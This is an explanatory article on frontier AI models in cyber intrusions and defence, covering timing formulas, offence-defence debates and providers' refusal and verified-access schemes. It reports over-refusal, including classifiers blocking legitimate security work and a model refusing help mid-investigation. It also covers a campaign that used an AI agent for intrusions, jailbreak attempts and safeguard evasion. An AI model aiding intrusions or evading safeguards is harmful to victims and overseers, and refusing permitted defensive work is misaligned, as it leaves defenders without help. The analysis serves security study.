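# Frontier language models in cyberattacks and the speed of defence

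## How a network intrusion unfolds and how the speed of defence is measured

In a network intrusion, someone enters an organisation's computers without authorisation and then copies data, encrypts it for ransom, or stays and watches. People used to do most of this work by hand, with specialised software. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can now carry out many of the steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines general-purpose AI as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Because of this breadth, defenders can also use frontier models to look for intruders and repair flaws. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, showed that it matters in practice which side gains more speed.

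### The stages of an intrusion

Security staff commonly describe intrusions with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. It lists fourteen attacker goals, or "tactics", from reconnaissance to impact. These tactics correspond closely to the phases of an attack, according to IBM's *MITRE ATT&CK framework*.

In a typical theft of data, the intruder starts with reconnaissance, finding out which of the target's systems face the internet and what software they run. The intruder then gets in through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. The account used to get in often has few rights, so the intruder tries to gain privileges, which Palo Alto Networks, a security company, defines as higher-level permissions. Next comes lateral movement, the spread from the first compromised machine to others in the same network, because the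 machine that is easiest to enter seldom holds what the intruder wants. Finally, the intruder collects the valuable data and sends it out, a step called exfiltration. Most of the other tactics on MITRE's list support this sequence, for example by keeping a foothold or avoiding detection.

Attackers now break into networks most often by exploiting software flaws. Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* puts the share of breaches that began with flaws at 31%. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, found almost the same share, 32%, in the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. But flaws had already ranked first in Mandiant's cases for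 six years running, so the change in Verizon's study may partly reflect whose cases it counts.

Some intrusions skip stages. An intruder who starts with an administrator's password has no further privileges to gain, and ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber Threat Report* (2026) links this shortcut to faster attacks. Such an intruder is also harder to detect. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, found no malicious software in 82% of its detections in 2025, because intruders used valid accounts and approved connections that blended into ordinary activity.

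### What an agent adds

A language model that only answers questions can explain an error message, but a person has to run the next command, read the output and return with another question. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps by using software tools and reading the results. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) describes the usual agent as a model, a set of outside programs it can call, and surrounding software that runs them in a loop. The model drafts a plan, calls a tool, receives the output as text and uses it to choose the next step. When an attempt fails, the model can use the error message to try again. An operator can also run several agents at once, each on a different part of the target.

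Early systems suggested next steps to a human operator, while newer ones carry out whole stages of an intrusion themselves. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older version of PentestGPT, which relies on a human operator, with a newer one that runs autonomously. PentestGPT is an agentic offensive framework, meaning software that lets a model run attack tools in sequence. Such frameworks are built for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, but criminals use them too. Typical difficulties for agents include keeping to a coherent strategy over many steps and deciding when to abandon one line of attack for another.

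MITRE has mapped one real campaign onto its stages. In September 2025 an espionage group, probably linked to China, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The agent surveyed networks, looked for flaws, gathered passwords, moved between systems and sorted the stolen data. Human operators broke the campaign into separate tasks and reviewed a summary of the collected data before any of it left the victims' networks. Between those human decisions the agent could proceed without waiting for anyone. An agent can therefore shorten an intrusion without being more skilled than a human expert, because it removes the pauses in which a person reads, thinks, sleeps or attends to another victim.

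### The defender's work

Defence also has stages, and the standard American account of them comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an "event" as any observable occurrence on a computer system, such as a login or a software update. An "incident" is an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that breaks security rules. Detection means finding incidents among events. Monitoring software records far more events than people can read, so filters have to select which ones analysts see. Filters that are too loose overwhelm analysts with false alarms, but tightening them too much means missing the intruder. Nelson and colleagues also point out that the signs of an incident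 may be more obvious later in an attack, when the damage may be much larger.

Next comes triage, in which analysts confirm that an incident has occurred, estimate how serious it is and decide what to handle first. They then investigate what happened, in what order, on which machines and through which weakness. This step includes malware analysis, the study of malicious code to learn what it does and how to detect it. Nelson and colleagues consider estimating an incident's extent one of the hardest parts of the job. If investigators overlook one compromised machine, the intruder can continue the attack from there.

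Containment stops the intrusion from spreading, for instance by moving an infected computer to an isolated network. The organisation then removes the intruder's software, disables the accounts the intruder used, installs software updates (patches) to fix the flaws that allowed the intrusion, and restores systems from clean backups. Incident response is all of this work, from confirming the intrusion to repairing the damage. When NIST issued its previous guide in 2012, response and recovery usually took a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months.

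A team that contains an intrusion immediately may shut down a machine the business needs or miss part of the intrusion. It can learn more about where the intruder has been by watching for longer, but the intruder may gain further access in the meantime. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting software take some containment actions automatically, and they want staff to still be able to choose such actions manually. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, proposes using AI for detection, investigation and response, as well as for hardening systems before an attack.

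### The timing comparison

Whether all this work is fast enough depends on what the intruder can do in the same time. The security writer Winn Schwartau introduced a formula for this comparison in 1999, under the name Time-Based Security. A system is secure when P > D + R, where P is the time a protective barrier holds, D is the time to detect an attack and R is the time to react. His example is a jewellery shop with a plate-glass window. The glass doesn't delay a burglar at all, the alarm goes off within a second and the police need about two minutes. The shop is therefore exposed for about 121 seconds, and its owner can ask how much a burglar could carry away in that time.

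Schwartau advises treating P as zero for computer networks too, because nobody can measure how long their protections will hold. In his network example, detection takes 10 seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, getting that person to a place where they can act takes five, and fixing the problem takes two, for a total exposure of 9 minutes and 10 seconds. A detector ten times as fast would save only nine seconds, because people and procedures account for nearly all the delay.

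His reaction time leaves out investigation, which in a real network can take longer than anything else. With that step separated out, the condition for a successful defence is:

D + I + C < G

Here D is the time from entry to detection, I is the time to investigate, C is the time the containment action takes, and G is the intruder's time from entry to its goal. The three terms on the left add up to the time to contain, which runs from the intruder's entry until it can do no further harm. A defender can win by shortening any of these three, or by lengthening G with barriers inside the network that slow lateral movement.

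Security companies publish several measurements that bear on the formula. CrowdStrike's "breakout time" is the time from first entry to lateral movement. ReliaQuest uses the same measure for its own customers, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* also gives ReliaQuest's figure for the fastest data theft. Mandiant reports the "hand-off", when a group that specialises in gaining access passes it to another group, and "dwell time", how long an intruder is present before anyone detects it.

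| Measure | Figure for 2025 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, criminal intrusions | average 29 minutes; fastest 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| Breakout time, ReliaQuest customers | average 34 minutes; fastest 4 minutes | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Removal of data, ReliaQuest customers | fastest 6 minutes | Infosecurity Magazine |
| First entry to hand-off | median 22 seconds | Kutscher |
| Dwell time, all investigations | median 14 days | Kutscher |
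| Dwell time, espionage | median 122 days | Kutscher |

By these numbers, Schwartau's imaginary team would have about 20 minutes to investigate an average criminal intrusion. In the fastest intrusion, the intruder would have reached a second machine before the notification went through. Breakout happens before the intruder reaches the goal, but it is a useful deadline because until then the defender may have only one machine to isolate.

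The 22-second median time to hand-off calls for more caution. The median was over eight hours in 2022, and Kutscher attributes the fall to groups that install their partners' tools during the first infection. Defenders have lost a quiet period in which a minor alarm could serve as a warning, but the figure does not measure how long an intruder takes to finish its work. Hand-offs also occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

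Breakout times in minutes and dwell times in days come from different sets of cases, so the gap between them does not show that defenders nearly always lose. An organisation that stops an intrusion within minutes may never call in Mandiant, and its case may therefore be missing from the dwell-time data. Espionage also fits the formula badly, because a spy who reads a company's mail for months has no single moment of success, and late containment still protects whatever the spy has not yet read. None of these timings separate intrusions that used AI from the rest.

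Public data on the timing of intrusions were once even scarcer. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, searched an open database of breaches up to 2016 for the quantities in Schwartau's formula. Of 1,795 incidents involving hacking or malicious software, 150 had an exact discovery time, averaging about 198 days, and only five had an exact time for the removal of data. The companies that publish timings today have far more cases, but each draws them from its own clients and sells products it advertises as fast.

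### The race between fixing a flaw and exploiting it

Defenders and attackers are in a separate race before any intruder gets inside. Once someone learns of a flaw in a piece of software, its maker has to write a patch and every organisation that uses the software has to install it, while attackers work out how to exploit the flaw. Time to exploit is the interval between a flaw becoming known and its first use in an attack. A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix when someone finds or exploits it.

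Kutscher estimates the mean time to exploit in 2025 at minus seven days. Mandiant counts from the release of the patch, so attackers used the flaw, on average, a week before a fix was available. CPO Magazine reports that in Verizon's data the median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43, and organisations patched only 26% of the critical flaws in the American government's catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit. They also faced 50% more critical flaws that needed patching. Subtracting the time to exploit from the time to patch would be wrong, because the first is a mean, the second is a median, and they describe different sets of flaws. But even an organisation that installs every patch on the day of its release is open to attacks that come earlier.

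If the defender loses the race to patch a flaw, an intruder can use it to enter the network, and a second race begins inside. A defender who patches late can still detect and isolate the intruder before they reach anything of value, but the patch itself does not remove an intruder who is already inside. A model that finds flaws faster changes the race to patch, while the race inside the network depends more on how quickly someone can interpret an alarm and act on it.

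### Requests, refusals and who runs the model

Attackers and defenders ask models many of the same questions. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer may ask in order to repair the code and a thief may ask about code they have copied. A request to explain what a malicious program does can come from an analyst responding to an incident or from a criminal who wants to improve the program. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, defensive and offensive work often rest on the same underlying knowledge. They differ in who is asking and what that person will do with the answer, and the text of a request is poor evidence of either.

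Developers still have to decide which requests to allow. A refusal is a model's or provider's rejection of a request judged harmful. Often the model itself refuses because its developer has trained it to decline certain kinds of help. A safety classifier is a separate program that screens requests and answers and can block them, even when the model would have complied. The developer can adjust a classifier without retraining the model. Whether the model refuses or a classifier blocks the request, an analyst with an urgent question doesn't get an answer.

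A model's safeguards consist of refusals, classifiers and account monitoring. Developers combine them because each sometimes fails. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. Safeguards also hinder legitimate users, and some providers offer verified access, which relaxes safeguards for security professionals whose identity or employer the provider has checked. For one such scheme, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* lists malware analysis among the tasks the model can handle, but says that authorised penetration testers may still meet refusals.

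All this assumes that the developer controls access to the model, as it does with a hosted model, which people use through the developer's service and under its rules. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run on their own computers. *Big Enough to Break Out* used both kinds, running Claude through a commercial provider and the openly available Kimi K2.5 on ordinary university machines. An open-weight model may also have been trained to refuse requests, but the user can alter it, and its developer cannot monitor how it is used or close the user's account. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was almost certain that most threat groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. Defenders can also run open-weight models on their own machines, which lets them avoid sending evidence from an incident to an outside company. The *International AI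 Safety Report* update estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

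## Three views on whether attackers or defenders gain more

Attackers and defenders can run many of the same models, so the dispute is about which side gains more from them. Scholars call this the offence-defence balance, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. The term comes from military studies, where it compares what each side must invest to win, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025). Writers have since broadened the term, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that it can refer to the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage or the difficulty of an operation. If attacks doubled in number but each did a quarter of the damage, the balance would move in opposite directions under two of these meanings.

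Dave Chismon of the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, expects attackers to gain more in the short term. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that defenders can keep pace and eventually gain the advantage. The NCSC also says that basic security decides the outcome, because models mostly exploit weaknesses that organisations could have removed long ago. These positions overlap, as Anthropic shares some of Chismon's worry about the next few years, and Chismon helped write the NCSC's advice on basic security.

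### Attackers gain more in the short term

Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, starts from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political (*One does not simply defend agentically*, NCSC, September 2026). An attacker needs to know whether a flaw is exploitable and how to avoid detection, while a defender often knows what to do but can't get it done. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, repeats some of the NCSC's examples: finding the money to replace an old server, persuading whoever runs a system to allow time for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it will break.

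Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's point that attacks give a clear signal of success, such as when an exploit works or malicious software contacts its operator. This signal matters because agents work by trial and error. Defence often gives no such signal. A firewall rule that has blocked nobody this month may be working perfectly or useless, and an agent reading the month's records can't easily tell which.

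Defenders also have more to lose from mistakes, because they act on the systems they are trying to protect, while a failed attack may simply fail. A patch can cut off staff's remote access to the network, and a new firewall rule can stop part of the business. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between a botched defence that stops the company's computers and an attack that does the same, except that they "can't shout at an attacker over the phone." A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can."

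*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* adds the familiar argument that attackers need only one success, while defence has to be reliable. This matters more when attempts take little effort. If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking into any one organisation and tries 200 of them, it has about an 87% chance of getting into at least one, provided the attempts are independent. If a defensive agent makes 200 changes to a company's live systems, each with a 1% chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one outage is also about 87%, under the same assumption. An attacker would find the first agent useful, but a company would probably switch off the second.

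Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, draws the same contrast in a lighter tone. His attacker starts an automated campaign against tens of thousands of targets and goes to lunch, since he doesn't need a change board's approval or have to wait for a budget. His defender is an airport with a computer that still runs Windows XP because other software on it depends on something even older.

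Futurescot reports that the NCSC also saw the potential for frontier AI to shift the balance in favour of attackers. Anthropic made a stronger prediction in a draft it accidentally leaked before announcing its model Claude Mythos Preview. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft, in which Anthropic expected a wave of models able to exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders."

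Chismon's argument is strongest for actions that change live systems, but much defensive work does not change them. In the timing condition D + I + C < G, an agent that only reads logs can shorten detection (D) and investigation (I) without endangering anything the business depends on. His objection applies mainly to containment (C) and patching. He accepts this, and recommends that organisations begin with low-risk uses such as summarising reports about current threats for human analysts. For anything riskier, the NCSC suggests judging an automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one employee's laptop would do well by those criteria, since someone can reconnect it in minutes, while disconnecting a hospital's patient records would do badly.

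Failure is also riskier for attackers than the argument implies. Each failed attempt can set off an alarm, so an agent that tries a hundred things gives the defender many chances to notice it. A criminal with thousands of other targets may not care, but a spy who needs to stay hidden in one particular ministry will.

Chismon's warning was mostly a forecast when he wrote it. Martin observed that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC did report a marked rise in attacks two months later, but that alone does not show that attackers gained more from AI than defenders did.

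Chismon thinks autonomous defence is worth pursuing, and his own agency is building it. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* describes a planned national system in which agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon thinks nobody has yet solved the problem of making such actions safe enough, and he wants organisations to keep improving their security in traditional ways while researchers work on it.

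### Defenders can keep pace

Anthropic's researchers base their optimism partly on the history of fuzzers, which are programs that feed huge numbers of random inputs to a piece of software and check for crashes, which often reveal flaws. When companies first ran fuzzers at large scale, people worried that they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but fuzzers have since become a standard defensive tool. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, expect language models to follow the same course "eventually", because defenders will be able to fix flaws before new code ships and attackers can exploit them.

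Fuzzers are an imperfect precedent, because a fuzzer finds a crash but a person still has to work out how to exploit it. Carlini and colleagues found that their model could often find flaws and exploit them, and that the same improvements made it better at patching and exploiting. They accept that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release models carelessly, and they expect a difficult transition even if the companies are careful. Their view of the next few years is therefore close to Chismon's.

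OpenAI makes a more detailed case that defenders can do more with a model than attackers can. In *The Defender's Window*, its co-founder Greg Brockman urges security teams to give an agent access to their code, system settings, technical documents and logs. With the source code, the human-readable text of a program, an agent can look for mistakes directly. An outsider without it has to infer them from how the program behaves or from its compiled form, and only the owner can fix them. Logs are just as useful because they record what has happened inside the network, including any traces an intruder left.

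Brockman tried this on his personal website by asking a publicly available OpenAI model to assess its security. In about 15 minutes, the model found 13 problems, many of them probably harmless on their own. It then spent about an hour fixing them, partly by moving the site to another hosting service and removing an outdated piece of software. Small problems like these usually persist because nobody has the time or knowledge to fix them, so the example fairly represents many small sites. But Brockman's site was simple, he could approve every change himself, and he would have lost little if it had gone offline for an afternoon. He faced none of the political problems that Chismon considers decisive.

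Defenders may also get the best models first. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave selected defenders early access to their models' strongest security capabilities, Anthropic through *Project Glasswing* (2026). OpenAI does not want such access to stay with a small circle of approved partners. According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, the company aims to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. The security consultancy NCC Group argues that even after a general release, attackers have to take great care to conceal themselves, while defenders can use the most capable models openly.

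Finally, defenders can share their work. In August 2026 OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* urged organisations to exchange tools and verified fixes, so that the work of one helps protect many others. Google and Anthropic signed it, according to CPO Magazine. If a million organisations use the same program, one repair can protect all of them once they install it, but an attacker who finds the flaw first has a way into all of them. The benefit of sharing therefore depends on how quickly users install the repair.

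Brockman also expects AI to change the longer-term economics of security "in ways that fundamentally advantage defenders." OpenAI has started to train models specifically to write secure code, and he hopes that their mathematical ability will make formal verification practical. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification. It could rule out whole classes of mistakes in new software, but a proof covers only the behaviour that someone specified, and it doesn't help with old programs that nobody verifies or replaces.

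Some of these advantages are already shrinking. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that advanced models can find and exploit new attack paths in real systems without source code. Source code is still useful to defenders, but having it is less of an advantage. Early access is also temporary. By Brockman's own account, open-weight models with security capabilities have followed only a few months behind the frontier. That gives defenders plenty of time to search code for flaws, but very little to replace old computers like those at an airport.

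Both companies sell the models they urge defenders to use, so their wording deserves a close look. They write of a "window" that will close and of what will happen if organisations act decisively, which amounts to a claim that defenders can win under certain conditions. A former head of the NCSC has doubts about the underlying assumption. He told Computer Weekly that security has so far rested partly on the fact that anyone who can use advanced code for harm can normally also use it for an offsetting good, and that AI puts this into question.

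Assuming that attackers begin with the advantage would be equally hasty. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* examined the costs and benefits of Stuxnet, a sabotage operation against Iran's nuclear programme, and identified three factors that undermine any general advantage for attackers in cyberspace. The AI Security Institute likewise wrote with the NCSC about how organisations can "retain a defender advantage", which implies that they already have one.

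### Basic security decides the outcome

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, instead emphasised that the threat was growing because attackers could now find and exploit, at scale, weaknesses that organisations used to tolerate, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a summary of a chapter in its annual review, the NCSC similarly judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

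Many organisations have escaped attack because nobody happened to look at them closely. A forgotten access key might sit unnoticed in a public place for years, but an agent can now find it in minutes. This does no harm if the organisation has cancelled the key, but an organisation that relied on obscurity loses its only protection. This would explain why the NCSC treated the AI-assisted incidents it described in November 2026 as a reason for urgency, even though it found no new kinds of weakness in them.

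The same reasoning makes the agency cautious about using AI to search for flaws. According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the agency advises that finding more flaws does not automatically make an organisation safer, and can make matters worse if nobody has a process for deciding which ones to fix. For most organisations, patching known flaws and controlling access still matter more than looking for zero-days. A critic of OpenAI's open letter, quoted by CPO Magazine, wanted the basics paid for before any public money went on adding AI to insecure infrastructure. These included taking industrial controllers off the public internet, keeping backups and making somebody responsible for each system's security.

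Chismon co-wrote the NCSC's November post on these incidents with two others, and its advice is consistent with his September argument. In September he compared how much AI helps attackers and defenders. The November post covers what protects an organisation now, while autonomous defence is still unreliable. If defenders cannot yet trust software to react at an attacker's speed, measures that need no quick reaction become more valuable. For example, closing entry points helps keep attackers out at any hour, and dividing a network well slows those who get in anyway.

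But Chismon's argument also explains why the advice is hard to follow. The NCSC has said that organisations could have prevented nearly everything it saw. They have had such advice for many years, yet in Verizon's data they left most of the known, exploited flaws unpatched, largely for reasons on Chismon's list, such as money, approvals and fear of breaking something. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment. SecurityBrief UK quotes a security specialist who saw a contradiction in the agency's plans for Cyber Shield, because the NCSC attributes many successful attacks to outdated systems and late updates, then proposes autonomous agents to fix those same problems. A faster repair tool will still be held up if nobody will approve the repair.

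A model that regularly broke in through previously unknown flaws would challenge this view more seriously. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told all organisations that progress in frontier models had changed their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* attributes this warning to two models having solved the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, which contained no deliberately planted flaws. The advice that followed was still basic: to connect fewer systems to the internet and patch in hours. Taking a system off the internet protects it even from undiscovered flaws. Patching in hours is very demanding, since organisations typically take weeks.

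Whether attackers or defenders gain more may depend on the defender. In May 2025 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* forecast a "digital divide" between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that do not. It described the chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027 as remote. A bank with a large security team could gain more from AI than its attackers do, while a small council gains less than the same attackers.

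### How more investment can favour attackers first and defenders later

Some of the disagreement is about timing, since Chismon writes about the short term and Anthropic's confidence is about the long term. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) shows how both could be right. It models how the balance changes as both sides invest more in a conflict, using contest success functions, which give the attacker's chance of success for any combination of the two sides' investments. In its simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks through undiscovered flaws, growing investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high.

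*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* calls the pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Its abstract suggests that the pattern may help explain the effects of AI that essentially scales up existing capabilities. An agent that searches code for flaws fits that description, since it does the same work as human researchers but much more of it.

A small calculation illustrates the mechanism. Suppose a program has N flaws that nobody knows about. Attackers search it and find each flaw with probability p. Defenders search it independently, also find each flaw with probability p, and fix everything they find at once. A flaw is useful to attackers only if they found it and the defenders missed it, so the expected number of useful flaws is:

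N × p × (1 − p)

When p is small, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so attackers can still use nearly every flaw they find. When p is large, defenders have already fixed most of the flaws attackers find. The number of flaws attackers can still use peaks at p = 0.5. The table shows the results for 100 flaws, and its last column assumes defenders fix only 26% of the flaws they find.

| Share each side finds (p) | Flaws attackers find | Left to attackers if defenders fix all they find | Left to attackers if defenders fix 26% |
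|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | about 44 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | about 69 |

If better models raised both sides from 0.1 to 0.5, attackers would have nearly three times as many useful flaws as before. A further rise to 0.9 on both sides would return that number to its original level. Whether AI appeared to favour attackers or defenders would therefore depend on which of the two changes someone measured.

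The last column shows how much depends on immediate repair. If defenders fix only a share f of the flaws they find in time to stop attackers using them, attackers keep N × p × (1 − f × p) flaws. This number starts to fall only when p exceeds 1/(2f). When f is one half or less, p cannot exceed that value, so every improvement in finding flaws leaves attackers with more of them. The 26% comes from Verizon's data on known, exploited flaws and measures something a little different from f, but it is well below one half. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues more generally that the reassuring half of the theory assumes companies will invest in defence, and that attackers gain if they alone invest.

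Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while. Carlini and colleagues found that their model could turn the public record of a flaw and its fix into a working attack without human help, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. Organisations are therefore in more danger than before until they install the fix.

The two sides are also unlikely to find the same share of flaws. If defenders find 90% and attackers 50%, attackers can still use 5 of the 100 flaws, but if the shares are reversed they can use 45. Giving defenders early access to models is meant to bring about the first case. The searches are not independent either, because two sides that run similar models will tend to find similar flaws. This probably helps defenders. If both sides found exactly the same flaws and defenders fixed them at once, attackers would have none left to use.

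Other simplifications make the later stage look safer than it is. The calculation treats N as fixed, but companies keep writing new code, which contains new flaws unless models also make the code cleaner. It counts flaws, but an attacker may need only one. The expected number of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss is nine at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, and it does not fall to about one until both sides find 99% of them. The calculation also leaves out stolen passwords, deceived employees and every other way in, which account for most of the breaches in Verizon's data.

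A commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, extends the idea to a time when both sides have adopted the same tools. Competition would then shift to what has not been automated, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and the use of insiders. Defenders could win the contest over software flaws and still face determined opponents.

### The facts on which the views part

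*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* doubts that an overall verdict on which side gains more is very useful, because the goal is to shift the balance towards defence whichever side is ahead. The facts behind the verdict are more useful, since they show where efforts to shift it would help.

Chismon's comparison depends on agents being able to get through most of an intrusion by trial and error. If they stall without an expert, the supply of experts still limits the number of attacks, and defenders have more time to prepare than he fears. In May 2025 the NCSC judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, so evidence of how far agents now get on their own helps show how urgent his warning is.

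Criminals and spies may not use models in the ways that succeed in tests, but records of real incidents can show how often they do and which weaknesses they exploit. If most attacks continue to exploit forgotten keys and unpatched systems, the case for basic security gets stronger. A growing share of attacks through previously unknown flaws would weaken that case, although investigators find such flaws harder to recognise.

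Detection and containment times test the claim that defenders can keep pace. Defensive agents may shorten detection and investigation enough to leave time for a person to approve the containment action, a decision Chismon considers unavoidable. If intruders reach their goal before anyone can make that decision, defenders will have to let software act alone or rely on barriers that slow intruders down.

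The long-term forecast from OpenAI and Anthropic depends most on repair. For it to hold, organisations must fix flaws and install the fixes almost as fast as models find them. The number of flaws discovered is a poor measure of repair. The useful measurements are the share of flaws that organisations repair before an attack and how long the repairs take.

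## Three views on what a model should refuse to do in security work

Brockman's advice to give an agent a company's code and logs assumes that the model will answer a security team's questions, but models sometimes refuse. Providers block many such requests because attackers make them too. In July 2026, Hugging Face had to switch models in the middle of an investigation after a hosted model refused to help. Some developers accept broad blocks as a condition of releasing a powerful model at all. Others would lift the blocks for people whose identity the provider has checked. Critics of hosted models want defenders to run models that no outside company can restrict. Anthropic blocks widely by default but makes exceptions for verified professionals, so much of the dispute is about whether such exceptions are enough.

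### Broad blocks on hosted models

The text of a request rarely reveals who is asking, so a thief can claim to be an authorised tester. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did something similar when it posed as a legitimate security firm. If such a claim were enough to lift a block, the block would be worthless. A provider with no better way to check who is asking has to decide by the subject of the request, and will turn away some honest people.

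Anthropic followed this reasoning with Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. The company shipped one model as two products, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out. The public got Fable 5, which has safety classifiers attached. A vetted group of defenders and infrastructure operators got Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, answers instead of Fable 5, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic considers this a far better experience than an outright refusal. By Anthropic's own measurements, this also makes Fable 5 perform about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, so the public gained almost nothing in this field from the stronger model.

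Models of this class can carry out reconnaissance and lateral movement as well as write exploits, so Anthropic designed the classifiers to catch offensive work in general. In one evaluation it set them to block requests outright, and Fable 5 made no progress on the offensive tasks. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards in that evaluation, but Anthropic also invited outsiders to attack them. They found no universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, in more than 1,000 hours of attempts. The AI Security Institute did make progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks preventing such techniques completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale, and it keeps all traffic to these models for 30 days partly for that purpose.

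Anthropic admitted at launch that the classifiers were stricter than it would like and sometimes caught harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude Fable 5*, published by CovertSwarm, a company that tests its clients' security by attacking them, objects that for anyone doing security work "that 5% is the job." The objection is fair, because the average covers all users. If security work made up 3% of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt every one of those sessions and the overall figure could still be below 5%.

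Anthropic's defence is that the alternative was a delay. It argued that starting with a very broad biology classifier let it offer Fable 5 to users while it worked on a narrower version. Broad blocks are easier to justify if they are temporary, but providers soon had a reason to keep them. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the American government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to supply an exploit. Anthropic replied that the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to its strongest models, but it added an improved classifier.

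Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. A provider that cannot verify nationality will also struggle to distinguish incident responders from intruders, which supports the case for blocking by subject. But providers have a strong incentive to block more than security requires, because one report of a leak led to the withdrawal of a flagship product, while no government has punished a provider for refusing too much.

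### Verified access

OpenAI argues that access should depend on who is using a tool (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). If a provider can check users' identities before they ask anything, it no longer has to guess their intentions from the wording of their questions. OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February, with automated identity checks (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). In April it began to widen the scheme to thousands of individual professionals and hundreds of teams. The scheme is now part of a set of security products called Daybreak and has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October.

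| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | individuals and organisations | incident response, malware analysis, detection, checking patches | none published |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | organisations | authorised penetration testing, controlled research on flaws | none published |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | individuals and organisations | incident response, malware analysis, detection, confirming flaws | two days |
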